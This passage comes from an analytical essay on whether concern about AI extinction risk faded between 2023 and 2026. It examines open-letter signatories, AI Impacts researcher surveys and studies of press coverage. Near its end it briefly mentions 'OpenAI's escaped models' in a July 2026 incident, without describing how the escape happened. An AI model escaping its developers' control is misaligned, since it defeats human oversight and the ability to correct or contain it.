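The last two entries are less certain than the others. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported on 30 July that Legg and Sutskever had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Neither was among the 20 people at the top of the list a day earlier, when it had 1,171 names, though less senior people were. Both men may have signed on the second or third day, as more than a hundred other people did. But the article makes at least one mistake about Sutskever, because it credits him with a comment about two cybersecurity tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, and *Pacing the Frontier* displays that comment under Song's name.

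Bengio and Russell signed every statement open to them. Hinton signed all but the pause letter, which came out while he still worked for Google. Wozniak signed both of the Future of Life Institute's texts but not the extinction statement. Harari appears to have done the same, judging from the quotations that Hardin collected for the 2025 launch. Nothing in these signatures suggests that the signatories' concern faded, though signing every statement also can't show that a person's concern has grown.

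Altman and Hassabis signed once, in May 2023. Altman's company endorsed Pacing the Frontier and helped with its wording, so the absence of his signature means little. Amodei, Schulman and Song signed in 2023 and again in 2026, and Legg and Sutskever probably did too. The first column of the table suggests that these five stayed engaged with the issue between the two signings.

Whether the seven people at the bottom of the table, from Altman to Sutskever, signed a statement followed what it asked for more closely than when it was published. None of them appears to have signed either statement that asked for a halt or a ban, including the pause letter of March 2023. All seven signed the statement on extinction two months later, which asked for neither, and up to five signed the 2026 statement, which also asked for neither. They were presumably about as worried in March 2023 as they were two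 months later.

Musk is the only one of the twelve who signed a request to halt AI development but not the later call for a ban. He also didn't sign the extinction statement, though signing it would have done him no harm, so his signatures are a poor measure of how worried he is.

### Why the company leaders were missing in 2025

One explanation for the missing names in October 2025 is that company leaders had become less worried. The Center for AI Safety still listed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as signatories of the extinction statement in January 2026, but this is weak evidence that they stood by it, because withdrawing a signature would have drawn press coverage and leaving it in place required no effort.

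Their remarks at the time are more useful evidence. The early 2026 forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* noted that Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and that Amodei had wished for more time. It found "not much daylight" between such remarks and the statement's demand. A loss of concern is an unlikely explanation for these three. It is harder to rule out for Schulman or Song, whose worry could have faded after 2023 and returned by July 2026, when several less senior signatories described being shocked by the pace of progress.

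Another explanation is that they were worried but disagreed with a ban. Dean Ball, who attacked the superintelligence statement and later signed Pacing the Frontier, is the clearest example, although he isn't one of the twelve. He didn't yet work for OpenAI when he objected to the ban, so he wasn't protecting an employer. Schulman's comment on Pacing the Frontier also fits this explanation. He signed because the statement would help people recognise "the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and he wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms without waiting for the government.

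One reply to the forum post suggested a subtler form of disagreement. A company leader who calls for everyone to stop, but intends to continue until they do, looks like a hypocrite. The reply argued that the superintelligence statement should have made clear that any commitment applied only if the whole world coordinated. Pacing the Frontier comes close to this by acknowledging the pressure not to slow down alone, so someone can sign it and keep working at an AI company without contradiction.

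The remaining explanation is commercial interest, which almost perfectly separates the four of the twelve who signed in October 2025 from the eight with no known signature. The four were Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak, and none of them ran or worked for a frontier AI company. All of the eight except Song had a frontier company's interests to protect, and Song had joined such a company by the following summer.

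But Peng Zhang and Leo Gao signed despite having a commercial interest. Song, who was still a professor in March 2023, doesn't appear on the pause letter either, and an employer's interests can't easily explain that.

Disagreement and commercial interest would also produce much the same list of absentees. People who think a ban is a mistake are more likely to join an AI company, and joining one gives people reasons to think so. Twelve cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Still, absence in 2025 is poor evidence of reduced worry, because nearly all of the absentees hadn't signed the pause letter either, at the height of the first alarm.

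### What repeated surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys avoid the main weakness of signatory lists because the people running them choose whom to ask and can count those who don't answer. The best series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on two of these surveys.

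The two surveys are well timed for testing the letters. The first ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, before ChatGPT, and the second from 5 to 24 October 2023, after both the pause letter and the extinction statement. In 2022 the researchers invited people who had published at one of two leading conferences, and 738 of them, about 17 percent, answered. In 2023 they invited around 20,000 people who had published at any of six venues, and 2,778, or 15 percent, answered. Respondents from the four added venues had views similar to the rest.

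Each participant received one of several questions about extinction, chosen at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| Cause in the question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2022 answers | 2023 median | 2023 mean | 2023 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 149 | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
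| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 162 | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | – | – | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Neither median changed, while one average rose by half a point and the other fell by about one point. With so few answers in 2022, the surveys could have missed a real change of about four points in either direction, and medians respond little to change when many people answer in round numbers. Still, the surveys would have detected a large rise in fear among AI researchers between those two dates. An older and vaguer question, about the chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", had a median answer of 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*.

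The 2023 letters therefore seem to have publicised how worried researchers already were. The appearance of two famous letters within ten weeks doesn't show that researchers had suddenly changed their minds.

In 2022, researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, though researchers thought powerful AI was no more likely to be catastrophic than before. Expecting powerful AI sooner is a good reason to sign a letter, even for someone whose estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

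The surveys also show how someone can be hopeful about AI and still endorse a warning about extinction. In 2023, 68 percent of participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48 percent of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. About a third of everyone who answered therefore held both views.

Critics doubt that the percentages mean much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the questions and to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has become preoccupied with AI. The table partly supports them. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet its median was twice as high, so wording alone can evidently double the estimate.

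AI Impacts has a good defence against the charge that worried people were more likely to respond. Its *FAQ* explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that only about one in ten had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about that subject little or not at all, the median was also 5 percent. Nobody knows what the other 85 percent of those invited would have said. But if the wording or the sample inflated the answers, it probably did so by similar amounts in both years, so the two years can still be compared.

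A less careful sample can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people attending a Harvard event about the danger. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5 percent, against 16.2 percent among the AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and the event took place more than two years later, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to attend an event about one. People who sign open letters select themselves in much the same way.

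### After 2023

The series has no published results for the period when the superintelligence statement and Pacing the Frontier appeared. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon", and the Harvard study still used the 2023 figures for comparison in March 2026. The newer studies used different questions and respondents, so they can't extend the series.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Pacing the Frontier was about the same risk, so at least some of the worry behind that statement existed almost a year earlier, before the OpenAI incident of July 2026. The academics were more sceptical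 than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. The sample is small, and Krueger had signed the extinction statement, but the interviews took place when several commentators believed the alarm had passed.

Familiarity with the arguments may also affect who signs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about a catastrophe. This seems to conflict with AI Impacts' finding that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, but the two surveys measured different things, since someone can think about a subject without knowing the field's concepts. If the newer finding is right, the letters overrepresent experts who have studied the arguments. The finding doesn't show whether studying them made people worried or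 whether worried people chose to study them.

Experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three areas, out of 24, that worried them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Even the top choice was picked only about twice as often as it would have been at random (12.5 percent). The question covered only 2025 to 2030 and wasn't about extinction, but the result suggests that a statement about a single danger makes its signatories look more united than experts generally are.

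The most recent survey comes closest to the letters' demands. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI. This matches the tone of Pacing the Frontier but goes further than its text. Unlike the AI Impacts questions about extinction, which concern the probability of a disaster, this question concerns what to do about it. A researcher who has put the danger at 5 percent since 2022 could have opposed the pause letter and still want a slowdown in 2026, just because the systems in question now seem much closer.

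## Press coverage from 2023 to 2026

The AI Impacts surveys found researchers about as worried in October 2023 as they had been in the summer of 2022. Articles about AI's dangers multiplied between the two surveys, so people who followed AI through the news would have got a different impression. Commentators who later declared the doomsday debate over were probably judging partly by press coverage. Checking such impressions requires counting articles, and the result depends heavily on which ones are included.

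### Counts, shares and how long a story lasts

The narrowest measure is the number of articles that name a particular letter. This count is precise, but it includes articles that attack the letter and misses those by reporters who took up the subject because of the letter without naming it. A broader measure is the number of articles on existential risk from AI, whatever prompted them. A researcher can also measure their share of all AI news, or how long the coverage lasts.

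The number of articles about extinction can rise while their share of AI coverage falls. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI in one year, 100 of them about extinction. Two years later it publishes 4,000, 200 of them about extinction. The number of articles about extinction has doubled, but their share of AI coverage has halved, from 10 percent to 5 percent. If the newspaper publishes 40,000 articles on all subjects in both years, the share of all its articles that are about extinction has doubled, from 0.25 percent to 0.5 percent.

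All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The number of articles shows how often a regular reader comes across the warning. The share of AI news shows how much of the coverage is about extinction rather than other AI stories, such as new products, share prices and data centres. That share can fall without anyone becoming less worried, because AI companies are making more news of other kinds.

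How long coverage lasts is harder to interpret. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2023 that reporting on a new technology usually follows a hype cycle. It starts with grand promises, splits into predictions of utopia and catastrophe, and cools after a few months as reporters turn to practical effects. If he is right, this cycle, like fading novelty, could reduce coverage even while concern holds steady.

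AI reporting lacks follow-up, according to Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina. She says in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that by the time the harder questions have answers, "we've often moved on to the next new thing". A letter that drops out of the news after three days may therefore have been treated like most other AI stories.

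Controversy can keep a letter in the news longer. On 31 March and 1 April 2023, Reuters and Fox Business ran stories about researchers who objected to how the pause letter had used their work. A count of articles naming the letter would include both stories as uptake, although neither shows that anyone had become more worried about AI.

### What researchers have counted

Researchers have counted AI coverage for different purposes. Nerlich searched a news database for existential risk. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund looked for the language of danger on popular news sites (*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, 2024). Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers (*Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024). Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sorted news from 27 countries by the kind of harm it described (*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, 2025). Shen counted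 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether news about AI risk affects share prices (*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, 2026).

| Study | Sources | Period | Main count | Can it show change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerlich | English-language news in the Nexis database | 2005 to 8 June 2023 | Over 2,000 articles on AI and existential risk, about 200 of them in UK newspapers | Yes, until June 2023 |
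| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles from 18 free news sites | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | Danger language in 37.7% of AI articles before ChatGPT and 44.8% after | Only before and after ChatGPT |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion pieces | 2000 to 25 October 2023 | 11 on long-term risk, 31 on short-term risk, 32 on neither | Yes, until October 2023 |
| Allaham and colleagues | 16,312 articles reporting harms from AI | January 2022 to October 2024 | Existential risk in 7.24% | No, the period is pooled |
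| Shen | 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles | 2016 to 2025 | AI and risk words in 0.31% of articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025 | Yes, but not for extinction |

Nerlich ran her search nine days after the extinction statement, so it missed most of that summer's coverage. The first British article she found dates from 2007. Her total of 2,000 articles covers 18 years and does not show how many appeared in the spring of 2023.

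Ryazanov and colleagues give the clearest real example of how the number of articles with danger language can grow much faster than their share of AI news. The sites they studied published an average of 132 AI articles a month in the six months before ChatGPT and 842 a month in the six months after. Multiplying these averages by the percentages in the table gives about 50 articles with danger language a month before and about 377 after. The number rose more than sevenfold, while the share rose by only about a fifth. If the share had stayed the same, the number would still have reached about 317, so the growth of AI news in general accounts for roughly four-fifths of the increase.

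Even the modest rise in share has more than one possible cause. The average article mentioned AI 33 percent more often after ChatGPT, which gave it more chances to include a danger word. The researchers also measured danger language as a share of all the language around AI, which largely avoids this problem. That share rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent.

Most of the danger described in the coverage was not extinction. Two people classified 400 sentences containing danger language, half from before ChatGPT and half from after. Depending on the reader, AI was the source of the danger in 31 to 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 to 67.5 percent of the later ones. Many of the later sentences were about particular abuses, such as fraud. Broad or unspecified threats, the category most likely to include extinction, rose from 13–16 percent to 28–30.5 percent.

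The sample leaves out newspapers that require a subscription, including the New York Times, and ends the day after the extinction statement. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the sample could somewhat overstate the increase in coverage.

Bruinsma and colleagues found that opinion pieces about AI became much more common in Sweden from January 2023, but most of the growth was in pieces about short-term risks such as bias and job losses. They counted a piece as long-term if its main argument was about hypothetical or existential threats. Only 11 of the 74 pieces were long-term, so a few people can change the result, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of them. None came from a politician, a campaign group or an academic computer scientist. One of the researchers had co-written two of the 74 pieces, and argued in the title of one that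 scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, so colleagues classified both.

Allaham and colleagues have the largest sample on harms. They collected articles through GDELT, a global database of online news, and used GPT-4o to extract and classify the harms mentioned in each one.

| Risk category | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
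| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety | 8.29% |
| Existential | 7.24% |
| Environmental | 1.86% |

Existential risk ranks fifth of six categories, but the researchers started with 12 and kept only those that the model detected reasonably well. The 7.24 percent amounts to about 1,180 articles, or just under 3 percent of all 42,853 AI articles in the sample, including those that reported no harm. Existential risk's share was somewhat higher in Europe (9.0 percent) than in North America (6.7 percent), and higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent).

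The sample covers only free articles in English, and the model's classifications often differed from those of human readers. The researchers also combined all 34 months, which is a bigger problem for measuring change. An average of 7 percent could mean a steady 7 percent, or 20 percent in the summer of 2023 and very little afterwards.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, covered six countries over the same months and used a category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This category, which combined extinction with ordinary malfunctions, appeared in 20 percent of American articles that reported harms. Right-leaning American outlets tended to write about AI wiping out humanity, and left-leaning ones about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. The 20 percent is higher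 than the 7 percent in the other study because the category was defined differently, not because fear of extinction had nearly tripled.

### The missing count for October 2025

Of these studies, only Shen covers both 2023 and October 2025. Shen found that the share of Wall Street Journal articles containing AI and risk words rose about 25-fold in nine years, most sharply after 2022, so coverage of AI risk in this broad sense did not fade.

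But Shen's search was very broad. An article counted if it contained one of 33 AI terms and one of 139 words for risk, which included "fear", "crisis" and "instability". If the newspaper published about as much in 2025 as in an average year, nearly 3,000 articles met this test, or about eight a day. Many presumably mentioned AI and an unrelated risk. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics and read the 20 most typical of each. In four topics, three or fewer of the 20 discussed harm from AI in any detail.

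The open letters also don't seem to have driven the coverage. Shen examined the peaks in one group of articles, those on misinformation, and found that most came from government policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. New rules interest readers of a business newspaper. We can't tell from the 7.70 percent whether extinction received more or less attention in 2025 than in 2023.

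Search data could help measure concern, since people look up things that worry them. Ryazanov and colleagues reproduce a Google Trends chart in which interest in "AI" and "ChatGPT" surged after the chatbot's launch, but the chart ends in October 2023. Worry would also be hard to separate from curiosity, because someone who searches for "AI" may only want to try a chatbot.

A fair comparison would use the same search terms and outlets for the month after each statement, and count all AI articles as well as those on extinction. This should be possible with GDELT or with Media Cloud, the news archive that the Columbia Journalism Review used to measure early coverage of ChatGPT. A monthly count of the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, extended to 2026, would answer much of the question.

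Without such a count, observers contradict each other. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper critical of the doomsday argument, describes "a dramatic resurgence of existential-risk claims" in 2025. Three months later, the Canadian podcast introduction said that people had stopped talking about the end of the world. The paper's main examples, *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, show that prominent people were making the claims in 2025, but not how often the press reported them.

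### Outlets and headlines

The names of the outlets that covered each statement are easier to compare, though less informative. Reuters, the Financial Times and Fox Business covered the pause letter, and the New York Times and the Guardian covered the extinction statement. For the superintelligence statement, the Future of Life Institute reported "worldwide coverage" and listed the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post. It did not say how many articles appeared, and an organiser has every reason to list only its successes. Even so, major outlets were evidently still interested in October 2025.

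CNN covered Pacing the Frontier the day after its launch. ABC7 Los Angeles also ran CNN's story on its website, as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The table compares whom this headline and others from the days around each launch mention first. The headlines aren't a random sample, so small differences mean nothing.

| Statement | Source | Named first in the headline |
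|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Kahn (Fortune) | Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak |
| Pause letter | Hendrix | AI researchers, then executives |
| Pause letter | Computing | Researchers, then chief executives |
| Pause letter | Silicon Republic | 1,100 signatories |
| Extinction statement | Roose (New York Times) | Industry leaders |
| Extinction statement | Fortune | Sam Altman |
| Superintelligence statement | AFP | Celebrities, then "AI giants" |
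| Superintelligence statement | Nolan (Fortune) | Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, then "AI godfathers" |
| Superintelligence statement | Transformer | Meghan, Steve Bannon and the pope's AI adviser |
| Superintelligence statement | CBS News | "Big names" |
| Superintelligence statement | The Daily Beast | "Godfathers of AI" |
| Superintelligence statement | The Nation Thailand | Technology leaders |
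| Pacing the Frontier | ABC7 Los Angeles | Employees of AI companies |
| Pacing the Frontier | Notebookcheck | OpenAI and Anthropic staff |
| Pacing the Frontier | Nolan | AI workers |

Headlines featured researchers and executives in 2023, celebrities in 2025 and employees in 2026, mostly because the organisers had recruited different people. Fortune's editors seem to have kept the same preference for famous names. Its articles on the first three statements each opened with the most famous signatories, who were Musk and Wozniak, then Altman, then Prince Harry.

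Both headlines on the extinction statement also gave a poor picture of who had signed it. They opened with people from industry, who were a minority of the signatories, so someone who read only the headlines could easily have shared the critics' suspicion that the companies were advertising.

Scientists got more attention in interviews. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, tested public reactions to recent news items, including a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and a CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus. Both men argued for a pause. A comparison based on headlines alone would leave out much of what the researchers told the public that spring.

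In July 2026 some of the coverage overstated the demand. The CNN story on ABC7 Los Angeles began by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, whereas the statement asked for tools that would make slowing down possible. The story's next paragraph described the request correctly. The story also covered OpenAI's escaped models and a podcast interview in which Altman discussed pacing AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the attention was due to the statement.

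### Did the press inflate the alarm of 2023?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt thought that panic about AI had fallen by the end of 2024, and she blamed the press for much of its rise. Her Techdirt review of the year, *2023*, dates the turning point to February, when Roose described in the New York Times how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft's technology chief called the article one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. Weiss-Blatt thinks other outlets then competed to publish more frightening headlines. By June, TIME had "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes a headline about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" that might rise up "Like the Terminator".

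She also argued that reporters had overlooked an organised campaign. By her count, groups in the effective altruism movement had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on work about existential risk from AI. Readers should know who funds a campaign, but the funding does not show that its warnings are wrong.

Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told the Columbia Journalism Review that stories about machines coming to life were displacing a more important one, the concentration of money and power in a few companies. The experiments at the University of Zurich found no consistent sign that readers' own worries were being displaced in this way. The technology reporter Paris Martineau blamed the economics of journalism, since shrinking newsrooms need web traffic and alarming stories attract it.

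The warnings that reporters covered came from prominent people in AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google and said that he was afraid, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a sentence about extinction. Charlie Warzel of the Atlantic similarly told Straight Arrow that prominent people in AI had said their products would put most people out of work, and that asking about such claims is a large part of a reporter's job.

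Some media studies support the view that the press was passing on other people's alarm. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, sentences about AI more often reported what someone had said and more often mentioned people in positions of power. Warning language roughly tripled as a share of all language around AI. Editors still chose whom to quote and how prominently.

Other researchers doubt that alarm dominated the coverage. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times and leading newspapers in the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their finding that reporters treated AI as unavoidable but its effects as uncertain. All three newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons, perhaps partly because the extinction statement had made the same comparison. The Reuters Institute's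 *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found AI coverage largely positive and focused on the economy.

In 2023, Nicholas Diakopoulos told the Columbia Journalism Review that he was worried about the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. But two years later, he and other researchers found existential risk in only 7 percent of articles about AI's harms, and they saw little evidence that the press had given in to talk of doomsday.

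Weiss-Blatt's description of a press "flooded" with doomsday scenarios is therefore hard to accept for 2022 to 2024 as a whole. It could still be true of a few weeks in the spring and summer of 2023, which would not stand out in the pooled figures. Accurate reports can also add up to a misleading impression. Industry leaders had warned of extinction, but most researchers in the 2023 survey were optimistic on balance, and that result makes a much weaker headline than a warning from famous people.

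### The trouble with 2023 as a baseline

People who claim that concern has faded usually compare the present with the months of 2023 when alarm was highest, from the pause letter in March to TIME's cover in June. Almost any later period would look calm by comparison. In a hypothetical case, newspapers might normally publish 100 articles a month on extinction, but have published 400 in May 2023 because the subject was new, and 200 in October 2025. Coverage would have halved since the peak but would still be twice the normal level.

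The peak in press coverage is a particularly poor baseline for expert concern. The number of articles with danger language increased more than sevenfold after ChatGPT's release, while researchers' estimates of the risk barely changed, so coverage could also fall without researchers becoming less afraid.

Coverage may be a better guide to what the public is thinking about, although the press partly creates the awareness it appears to reflect. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name three events that might cause human extinction within a century, and 6.9 percent included AI. In April 2023, 12.3 percent of a new group of 350 did. After a single article or video, about 30 to 52 percent of participants, depending on the item, showed greater awareness of the risk. Less coverage could therefore lower public concern without any change in AI.

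Researchers have placed the peak in AI coverage too early before. In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, Nguyen and Hekman published a study of AI reporting in quality English-language media. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, it found that coverage had declined since 2018 and suggested that 2018 was the top of the hype cycle.
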